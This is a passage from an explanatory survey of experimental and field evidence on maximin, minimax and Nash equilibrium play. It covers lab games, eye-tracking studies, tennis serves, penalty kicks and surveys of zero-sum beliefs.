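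Row's choices are harder to interpret. A player who ignored Column's payoffs and considered Left and Right equally likely would choose Top when the payment is 320 and Bottom when it is 44, and so would a player who correctly predicted Column's choices. When the payment is 320 and 16 percent of Columns choose Left, Row earns an average of about 85 cents from Top and about 74 from Bottom, so choosing Top doesn't show whether Row players thought about their opponents.

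In 2003, Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey found that quantal response equilibrium fits a range of games with own-payoff effects very well if players are also risk-averse, and that the estimated risk aversion is similar from game to game. So people may be cautious about money, as they are with lotteries, without expecting the worst of the other player.

### How many people play maximin

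*Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2000) estimated how many people follow each of nine decision rules. Students at the University of Arizona played 18 games against changing partners and learned no results until the end. They then received 40 cents a point for one game drawn at random. The 45 people in the main group saw tables of closed boxes, one for each payoff. They could open any box as often as they liked, but only one at a time and without taking notes. Another 27 people saw all the payoffs at once. The two groups made similar choices, so having to look up the payoffs does not seem to have changed how people played.

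One of the games was:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 72, 59 | 26, 20 |
| **Middle** | 33, 14 | 59, 92 |
| **Bottom** | 28, 83 | 85, 61 |

The only equilibrium is Top and Left. Middle is Row's pure maximin action, because its worst payoff is 33, compared with 26 for Top and 28 for Bottom. A player who considers Left and Right equally likely should choose Bottom, which pays 56.5 on average.

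From choices alone, Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated that nobody in either group followed the pure maximin rule. When they also took into account which boxes people had opened, their estimate for the main group rose to 4.5 percent, or about two of the 45 people, and those two fitted the rule poorly. Nearly everyone else seemed either to treat the partner's actions as equally likely or to choose a best reply to a partner who did so, with about 45 percent of the group in each category. Ernan Haruvy, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had earlier run an experiment designed to detect optimists and pessimists, and found a few optimists and no pessimists.

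The estimate covers only pure maximin actions, but Row can guarantee herself more by mixing. If she plays Top with probability 0.55 and Bottom otherwise, she expects about 52 points whatever Column does, whereas Middle guarantees only 33. A mixture of Top and Bottom can beat Middle against both of Column's actions, so her true maximin strategy never uses Middle, and no belief about Column could justify choosing it. The same holds in every game of the experiment where the pure maximin action differs from the best reply to equal probabilities. Someone who mixed to get the best guarantee would have appeared to switch between other rules.

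Given how people played, a subject who always followed maximin would have earned 84 percent as much as one who predicted the other subjects' choices perfectly, compared with 97 percent for a subject who always chose the equilibrium action.

These results fit Ismail's view that maximin predicts behavior poorly outside zero-sum games. Healy's experiment is a partial exception, since some players in one game chose the maximin action even though another action was better given what they expected the opponent to do. People may be cautious in particular games without following maximin as a general rule.

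Hargreaves Heap and Seven suggest that maximin may describe people better when they are unsure of each other's preferences. The Arizona experiment does not test this, because subjects could look up their partners' payoffs at any time. A better test would show players their own payoffs but hide their opponent's, in games where maximin and other rules predict clearly different choices. The comparison by Brunner and colleagues comes closest. In it, players who could not see their opponent's ranking were drawn to their own best outcome as well as away from their worst.

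### What makes a rule strategic

Treating an opponent's actions as equally likely seems less strategic than working out what the opponent wants, but the difference is hard to define. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018) point out in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* that a rule described in terms of beliefs about the other player may have another description that does not mention beliefs, so the description alone doesn't show whether the rule is strategic. Maximin, for example, can be described as guarding against the worst case or as a best reply to a particular conjecture.

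Wright and Leyton-Brown instead consider which payoffs affect a player's behaviour. A rule, in their sense, gives the player's action probabilities for every possible game. It is strategic if it meets two conditions:

- Other responsiveness: changing only the other players' payoffs changes the probabilities in at least one game.
- Dominance responsiveness: the probabilities differ between any two games if an action is strictly dominant in the first and another action strictly dominates it in the second.

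The first condition requires some attention to other players' payoffs, and the second requires a minimal concern for one's own. A Nash equilibrium strategy meets both. Maximin and minimax each meet only one, so neither rule is strategic. Maximin fails the first condition because it never uses the opponent's payoffs, and minimax fails the second because a minimax player would choose a dominated action if it hurt the opponent more.

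A rule can also use both players' payoffs without being strategic. Wright and Leyton-Brown call a rule elementary if it uses the same formula to reduce each cell's payoffs to one number and then depends only on those numbers. (A technical condition prevents the formula from encoding several payoffs in the digits of one number.) They prove that no elementary rule is strategic. Conversely, any rule that is dominance responsive but not elementary is strategic.

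For example, a player might add up the two payoffs in each cell and choose an action that could lead to the highest total. Suppose Top always gives Row 3 and Column 1, while Bottom always gives Row 1 and Column 3. Top is dominant for Row, and swapping the two rows makes Bottom dominant. But every cell still totals 4, so a player who considers only totals behaves identically in both games and violates the second condition. The proof uses the same construction for any formula that assigns the same number to two outcomes with different payoffs for Row. The result also covers relative-maximin, which reduces each cell to the difference between the two payoffs.

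A best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to take each action is also elementary, since it depends only on a player's own payoffs. A best reply to a player who follows that rule is strategic, because finding it requires the other player's payoffs. By this definition, about half of the main group in Arizona were strategic, even though almost none of them consistently played equilibrium actions.

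A Row may use maximin because they can't see Column's payoffs, or because they have studied them and decided to play safe, and the definition of maximin doesn't distinguish the two. It is also hard to identify a rule from a few choices, especially if no theorist has described it yet. *Who is Strategic?* addresses this problem with a test that first checks whether a participant is deliberately following some fixed rule, known or unknown, and then whether that rule depends on beliefs about the opponent.

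### Who looks at the opponent's payoffs

The Arizona experiment hid payoffs in closed boxes and recorded which ones players opened. Judging by choices alone, 11 of the 45 people in the main group seemed to ignore their partners' payoffs. On average, they opened boxes with their own payoffs 13.7 times per game and boxes with their partner's payoffs 8.4 times. For the 23 people who seemed to choose best replies to such a player, the averages were 18.0 and 17.2.

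This suggests that people who ignore the partner's payoffs in their choices also look at them less. But the 11 people who seemed to ignore those payoffs still opened every box in the table, including all the partner's payoffs, in 67 percent of their games, compared with 78 percent for the other 23. They may have forgotten some payoffs by the time they chose, since they could not take notes, but they could have reopened the boxes for free.

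Eye-tracking gives a more detailed record because people don't have to click. Polonio, Di Guida and Coricelli (2015), in *Strategic sophistication and attention in games*, recorded eye movements in one-shot games that differed in which players, if any, had a dominant action. They grouped participants by how they looked at one class of games. Each person's way of looking stayed much the same across games, and the groups helped predict who would choose equilibrium actions in the other classes.

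Polonio and colleagues attributed departures from equilibrium to limited cognitive capacity in some people and to social motives in others. Eye movements can help distinguish these causes. A person who compares her own payoffs with one another may be ignoring the opponent. A person who compares the two players' payoffs within each cell is using the opponent's payoffs, but possibly to judge which outcome is fairest rather than to predict what the opponent will do. Counting how often people look at the opponent's payoffs would not distinguish these two uses.

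Devetag, Di Guida and Polonio, in *An eye-tracking study of feature-based choice in one-shot games*, also found that patterns of looking varied between people but were stable for each person. Only some participants both looked and chose in a way that matched a single level of strategic reasoning. In several studies of this kind, a minority of participants never looked at the opponent's payoffs, so they did not know them even though they were on the screen. Announcing the payoffs to everyone is therefore not enough to make them mutual knowledge.

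Some people may look less at the opponent's payoffs because they think less carefully. In *Gaze patterns disclose the link between cognitive reflection and sophistication*, Zonca, Coricelli and Polonio (2020) ran two eye-tracking experiments with two-by-two and three-by-three games and measured cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive answer before accepting it. People who scored higher made more strategic choices, and differences in how they looked at the payoff table fully accounted for this relationship. This fits the idea that reflection leads people to examine the opponent's incentives, but the correlation does not show that directing someone's gaze to the opponent's payoffs would change their choice.

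People can also understand a game and still predict the other player badly. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) let subjects freely look up the numbers that determined payoffs in 16 games. Most subjects understood the games and tried to earn as much as they could, but many departed from equilibrium because their model of how others decide was too simple.

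The Arizona study suggests that training can change how people use payoffs. In its most complex games, the 72 untrained subjects chose the equilibrium action between 15 and 51 percent of the time. Another 12 subjects, who were first taught about dominance and equilibrium, chose it about 90 percent of the time. Both groups had to open boxes to see the payoffs, and the trained subjects were much more likely to compare their own payoffs from different actions against the same action by the partner, which is the comparison needed to find a best reply. However, Costa-Gomes and colleagues paid the trained subjects only for identifying equilibrium actions. If they had played for points against untrained partners, who often chose other actions, they would sometimes have earned more by choosing a non-equilibrium action.

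## Observed zero-sum play and zero-sum beliefs

In most of these experiments, subjects could misjudge what their opponent wanted as well as what the opponent would do. When one player must win and the other must lose, there is little doubt about what each wants, so people who still depart from equilibrium must have a reason other than misjudging what their opponent wants.

### O'Neill's card game

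Barry O'Neill published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1987. Each player holds an Ace, a Two, a Three and a Joker, and both show one card at the same time. Player 1 wins if both cards are Jokers or if they are two different number cards. Otherwise Player 2 wins. O'Neill called the test "nonmetric" because he didn't have to measure how much anyone valued money. Since players can only win or lose, the prediction is the same whatever their attitudes to risk.

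In the only equilibrium, each player shows the Joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2. If Player 2 does this, every card gives Player 1 a 40 percent chance of winning. The Joker wins when Player 2 also shows it, and a number card wins when Player 2 shows one of the other two numbers.

O'Neill had 25 pairs of subjects play 105 rounds each, with five cents for the winner of every round. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, list the results for each subject, which give these averages:

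| | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows the Joker** | 40% | 36% |
| **Player 2 shows the Joker** | 40% | 43% |
| **Player 1 wins** | 40% | 41% |

The averages were close to the prediction, but many individual results were not. A subject who showed the Joker with probability 0.4 would nearly always show it in 31 to 49 percent of the 105 rounds. The actual shares ranged from 16 to 72 percent. The opponent of the subject who showed it 72 percent of the time won 83 percent of the rounds in which she showed a Joker and 21 percent of the others, but she showed it in only a third of the rounds and won 42 percent overall. If she had always shown the Joker and her opponent had not reacted, she would have won about 72 percent.

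O'Neill regarded his results as support for the theory, but Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined his data and found less support. In equilibrium, players draw a new card at random each round, so past cards don't help to predict the next one. But the subjects' choices were strongly correlated from round to round, and several subjects responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Responding to past cards makes sense only if they help to predict the next one, so Brown and Rosenthal concluded that these players did not believe their opponents were playing minimax. They also found no evidence that subjects came closer to equilibrium with experience.

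Some subjects might have intended to use the right probabilities but failed to produce a random sequence. In *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, Shachat (2002) checked this by having subjects in O'Neill's game specify their mixed strategies. Their play still did not match the equilibrium, so trouble with randomizing can't be the whole explanation. Doubt about payoffs can't be the whole explanation either, unless some subjects didn't care about winning.

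### Equal success rates

Professional athletes have far more practice at being unpredictable than students do, and more to gain from it. But nobody can look up the payoffs of a real match, so economists test a consequence of equilibrium that holds whatever the payoffs are.

Suppose a footballer taking a penalty has these chances of scoring:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
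| **Kick left** | 60% | 95% |
| **Kick right** | 90% | 70% |

If the goalkeeper goes left with probability q, kicks to the left score with probability 0.95 − 0.35q and kicks to the right with probability 0.70 + 0.20q. These are equal when q = 5/11, or about 45 percent. The kicker makes the goalkeeper indifferent in the same way by kicking left with probability 4/11, or about 36 percent. In equilibrium, 79 percent of kicks score in either direction. If the goalkeeper uses other probabilities, the two success rates separate:

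| Goalkeeper goes left | Success rate of kicks left | Success rate of kicks right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84.5% | 76% |
| 45% (equilibrium) | 79% | 79% |
| 60% | 74% | 82% |

A researcher therefore needs to record only where each kick went and whether it scored. Unequal success rates are evidence against equilibrium, but equal rates show only that the goalkeeper chose the right probabilities, because the success rate in each direction depends on the goalkeeper's choices. If the goalkeeper didn't react, a kicker who went left 80 percent of the time would have the same success rate in each direction as one who went left 36 percent of the time.

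### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Walker and Wooders applied this test to tennis. Most first serves go to one side of the receiver or the other, and the receiver tries to guess which. They used videotapes of ten long matches between top male players who knew each other's game well. The chances of winning the point depend on who is playing and on the side of the court, so Walker and Wooders analysed each combination of server and side separately in each match, which gave them 40 sets of serves.

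Servers won 64 percent of points after serving to the left and 65 percent after serving to the right. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in one of the 40 sets, when chance would produce about two. The same test on O'Neill's data gave significant differences for 10 of the 50 subjects, when chance would produce two or three. But the tennis players, like the students, switched between their options too often, so a receiver who noticed this could have predicted their serves better than chance.

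With only ten matches, the test could easily have missed moderate errors. In an example that Walker and Wooders constructed to resemble their data, receivers should guess left two-thirds of the time. If every receiver had guessed left only half the time, the test would have had a 58% chance of detecting this error.

Penalty kicks raise a different difficulty, because a kicker seldom faces the same goalkeeper twice. Suppose a kicker scores with 80 percent of kicks against one goalkeeper and 60 percent against another, whichever side he chooses. He faces each equally often, but kicks left two-thirds of the time against the first and one-third against the second. Overall, he scores with 73 percent of his kicks to the left and 67 percent of those to the right, even though both sides have the same scoring rate against each goalkeeper.

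In 2002, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose worked out which predictions still hold under this kind of pooling. They studied all 459 penalties from three years of top-level French and Italian football. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, report that the results fitted the model's qualitative predictions, such as that kickers choose the centre more often than goalkeepers do. Among 27 kickers with at least five penalties, five had success rates that differed by direction at the 10 percent significance level, compared with 2.7 expected by chance. Chiappori and his colleagues also found that scoring chances varied with the kicker but not with the goalkeeper, so pooling one kicker's penalties against different goalkeepers is less of a problem.

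Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found stronger support for minimax play. Across 1,417 penalties, the players' success rates were statistically the same in each direction. Unlike the tennis players, the footballers showed no sign of switching too often. Gauriot and colleagues point out that his analysis ignored differences between the opponents a player faced.

Their own, much larger study uses ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves in more than 3,000 professional tennis matches. For men, win rates on serves to the left and to the right differed no more than chance would produce. A sample this large would probably have revealed even a small common error, such as receivers guessing left 65 percent of the time instead of the correct two-thirds.

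Women's first serves fitted the prediction less well. The misfit came from matches where the receiver ranked below the median, while higher-ranked receivers equalized the server's chances. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men serve so fast that a receiver who guesses badly loses too often to reach the top tournaments. In women's tennis, a receiver can make up for poor guesses later in the rally.

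Both men and women changed direction too often. The estimates imply that a man who serves to each side equally often overall will follow a serve to the right with another to the right only 42 percent of the time, and a woman only 34 percent. Higher-ranked men came closer to 50 percent, but rank made no significant difference among women.

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, however, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) rejected equilibrium play for most of the elite servers they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. They distinguished serves aimed at the receiver's body from serves to either side, and allowed the server's chances of winning to depend on the score and on the directions of the last two first serves. Equilibrium requires every direction to give the server the same chance of winning the service game in each such situation.

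The studies disagree partly because they average over different things. Two serve directions can be equally good over a whole match even if one is better at certain scores. A small advantage on each point also becomes a larger one over a game. A server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 wins 62.3 percent of service games instead of 50.

Anderson and colleagues estimate that Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent by choosing the best direction each time, assuming Djokovic didn't notice the change. They don't recommend this strategy because it is predictable and receivers would eventually adapt. They also argue that frequent switching isn't necessarily a mistake, since repeating a serve may change how well the server hits it or the receiver returns it.

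Professional tennis players therefore seem to come close to equilibrium on average, but not in every situation. Anderson and colleagues describe the evidence from other sports as mixed, with strong support for equilibrium in penalty kicks and strong evidence against it in baseball pitching and some American football decisions.

### Do professionals take the skill into the laboratory?

In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) invited professional footballers and college students to play two games in a laboratory. One had the structure of a penalty kick, with equilibrium probabilities like those in the table above, and the other was O'Neill's card game. The professionals played very close to equilibrium in the penalty game, while the students were far from it.

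In the card game, the professionals' overall frequencies were 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 percent, compared with the predicted 40, 20, 20 and 20. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, calculated that frequencies this close to the prediction would occur only about one time in ten even if every player used the equilibrium probabilities.

Levitt and colleagues tried the card game with students, poker professionals and 32 players from three American soccer clubs. Between 20 and 45 percent of players, depending on the group, departed significantly from equilibrium, compared with about 5 percent of the soccer players in the earlier study. The students and poker professionals also played a two-action game called Hide and Seek, in which each player should choose red 67 percent of the time. Students chose it 61 percent of the time and poker professionals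 56 percent.

The American soccer players may not have connected the card game with their profession. Levitt and colleagues asked 12 of them whether it reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalty kicks. When they asked the other 20 directly about penalties, only five gave a clear yes.

The experiments differed in several ways that might explain the results. The Americans played against teammates in a locker room, for 75 rounds in each role, while the earlier footballers played members of other teams in a university laboratory, for 200 rounds in one role. But Wooders (2010) found in *Does Experience Teach?* that the original data did not fit equilibrium either. The professionals' probabilities changed during the experiment. Those who used a card too often in the first half tended to use it too seldom in the second, so their totals were closer to the prediction than their play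 at any given time. This looks more like balancing totals than drawing each card independently. The evidence that athletes can apply their skill to an unfamiliar game is therefore weak.

### Why success here cannot favour one rule

Because maximin, minimax and Nash equilibrium coincide in zero-sum games, even perfect equilibrium play would not show which rule the players were using. In the penalty table, the kicker goes left with probability 4/11 under all three, so evidence for or against that prediction applies equally to each. Economists who write that professionals "play minimax" are therefore not claiming that the players ignore their own payoffs.

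Athletes also don't need to calculate the right mixture. Walker and Wooders suggest that players may recognize it only subconsciously, and that good opponents quickly punish large departures from it. This is closer to learning through repeated play than to reasoning from known payoffs.

An opponent known to depart from equilibrium reveals more about how people play, because maximin and the best reply then differ. Levitt and colleagues had 13 poker professionals play the card game against a computer that chose each card with equal probability. Across both roles, maximin would have won half the rounds on average, and the best reply would have won 62.5 percent. The professionals won 57.5 percent, and 12 of the 13 beat the computer, so most of them were not just playing maximin. In Hide and Seek, they won only 50.9 percent against a similar computer.

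Another 21 poker professionals faced a computer that began with equilibrium play and increasingly exploited any patterns it detected. The instructions warned them that the computer would exploit their mistakes, which gave them a good reason to use maximin. They still departed from maximin, and won 48.5 percent of rounds in the card game and 49.6 percent in Hide and Seek.

### People who see the world as zero-sum

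Many people believe that one group's gain is usually another group's loss, even in situations where both could gain. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, measured this belief in an online survey of about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. Respondents said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with statements about four situations:

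- **Ethnic groups:** when one becomes richer, the others generally pay for it.
- **Citizenship:** economic gains for non-citizens generally come at a cost to American citizens.
- **Trade:** when one country makes more money, the other generally makes less.
- **Income:** when one income class becomes wealthier, other classes usually lose.

Opinions varied widely. "Agree" was the most common answer on income, while many people took no side on trade. People who gave a zero-sum answer to one question tended to give one to the others too, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues took this as evidence of a general zero-sum outlook and combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

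Younger people, Black and Hispanic respondents, and those with household incomes under $25,000 scored higher on average. So did Democrats, although both parties included people with high and low scores. People whose families had moved up economically over the generations tended to score lower, as did immigrants and their descendants. People with enslaved ancestors tended to score higher.

Respondents with higher zero-sum scores gave more support to redistribution and to affirmative action for women and Black Americans, but also to stricter limits on immigration. Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for redistribution rose by 0.13 from the lowest to the highest zero-sum score among the poorest respondents, and by 0.20 among those earning over $100,000. These are correlations, and they remained after Chinoy and colleagues controlled for party, education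 and several other beliefs.

The World Values Survey asked roughly 192,000 people in 72 countries to place themselves on a scale from the view that people can only get rich at others' expense to the view that wealth can grow until everyone has enough. People nearer the first view again tended to favour redistribution and restrictions on immigration. Those who had grown up during faster economic growth held less zero-sum views. However, this single question captures only part of what the American index measures. Its correlation with the index was 0.18 among the 8,801 Americans who answered both.

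Nobody appears to have shown that people with zero-sum beliefs use maximin or minimax. Chinoy and colleagues asked about beliefs and policies, not about how people choose actions in games. Hargreaves Heap and Seven conjecture that someone who considers every interaction zero-sum might always use a rule suited to zero-sum games. They acknowledge that the answers could reflect rivalry, in which case respondents might care about being ahead of others rather than about their own worst case.

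The survey questions concern wealth and large groups, while a game is zero-sum only if two particular players' utilities are opposed. Someone may believe that the rich gain at the expense of the poor and still expect to benefit from working with a colleague. Chinoy and colleagues also count a belief as zero-sum if it is that one side's gain causes a larger loss for the other side, but a game with those payoffs would not be zero-sum in the technical sense.

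If the conjecture is right, players who do not know their opponent's payoffs are more likely to use maximin than minimax. A player who sees only her own payoffs and assumes that her opponent's are the exact opposite will choose a maximin strategy, whether she is trying to protect her own payoff or limit his. To find her true minimax strategy, she would need to know his actual payoffs, and she could then tell whether the game is zero-sum.
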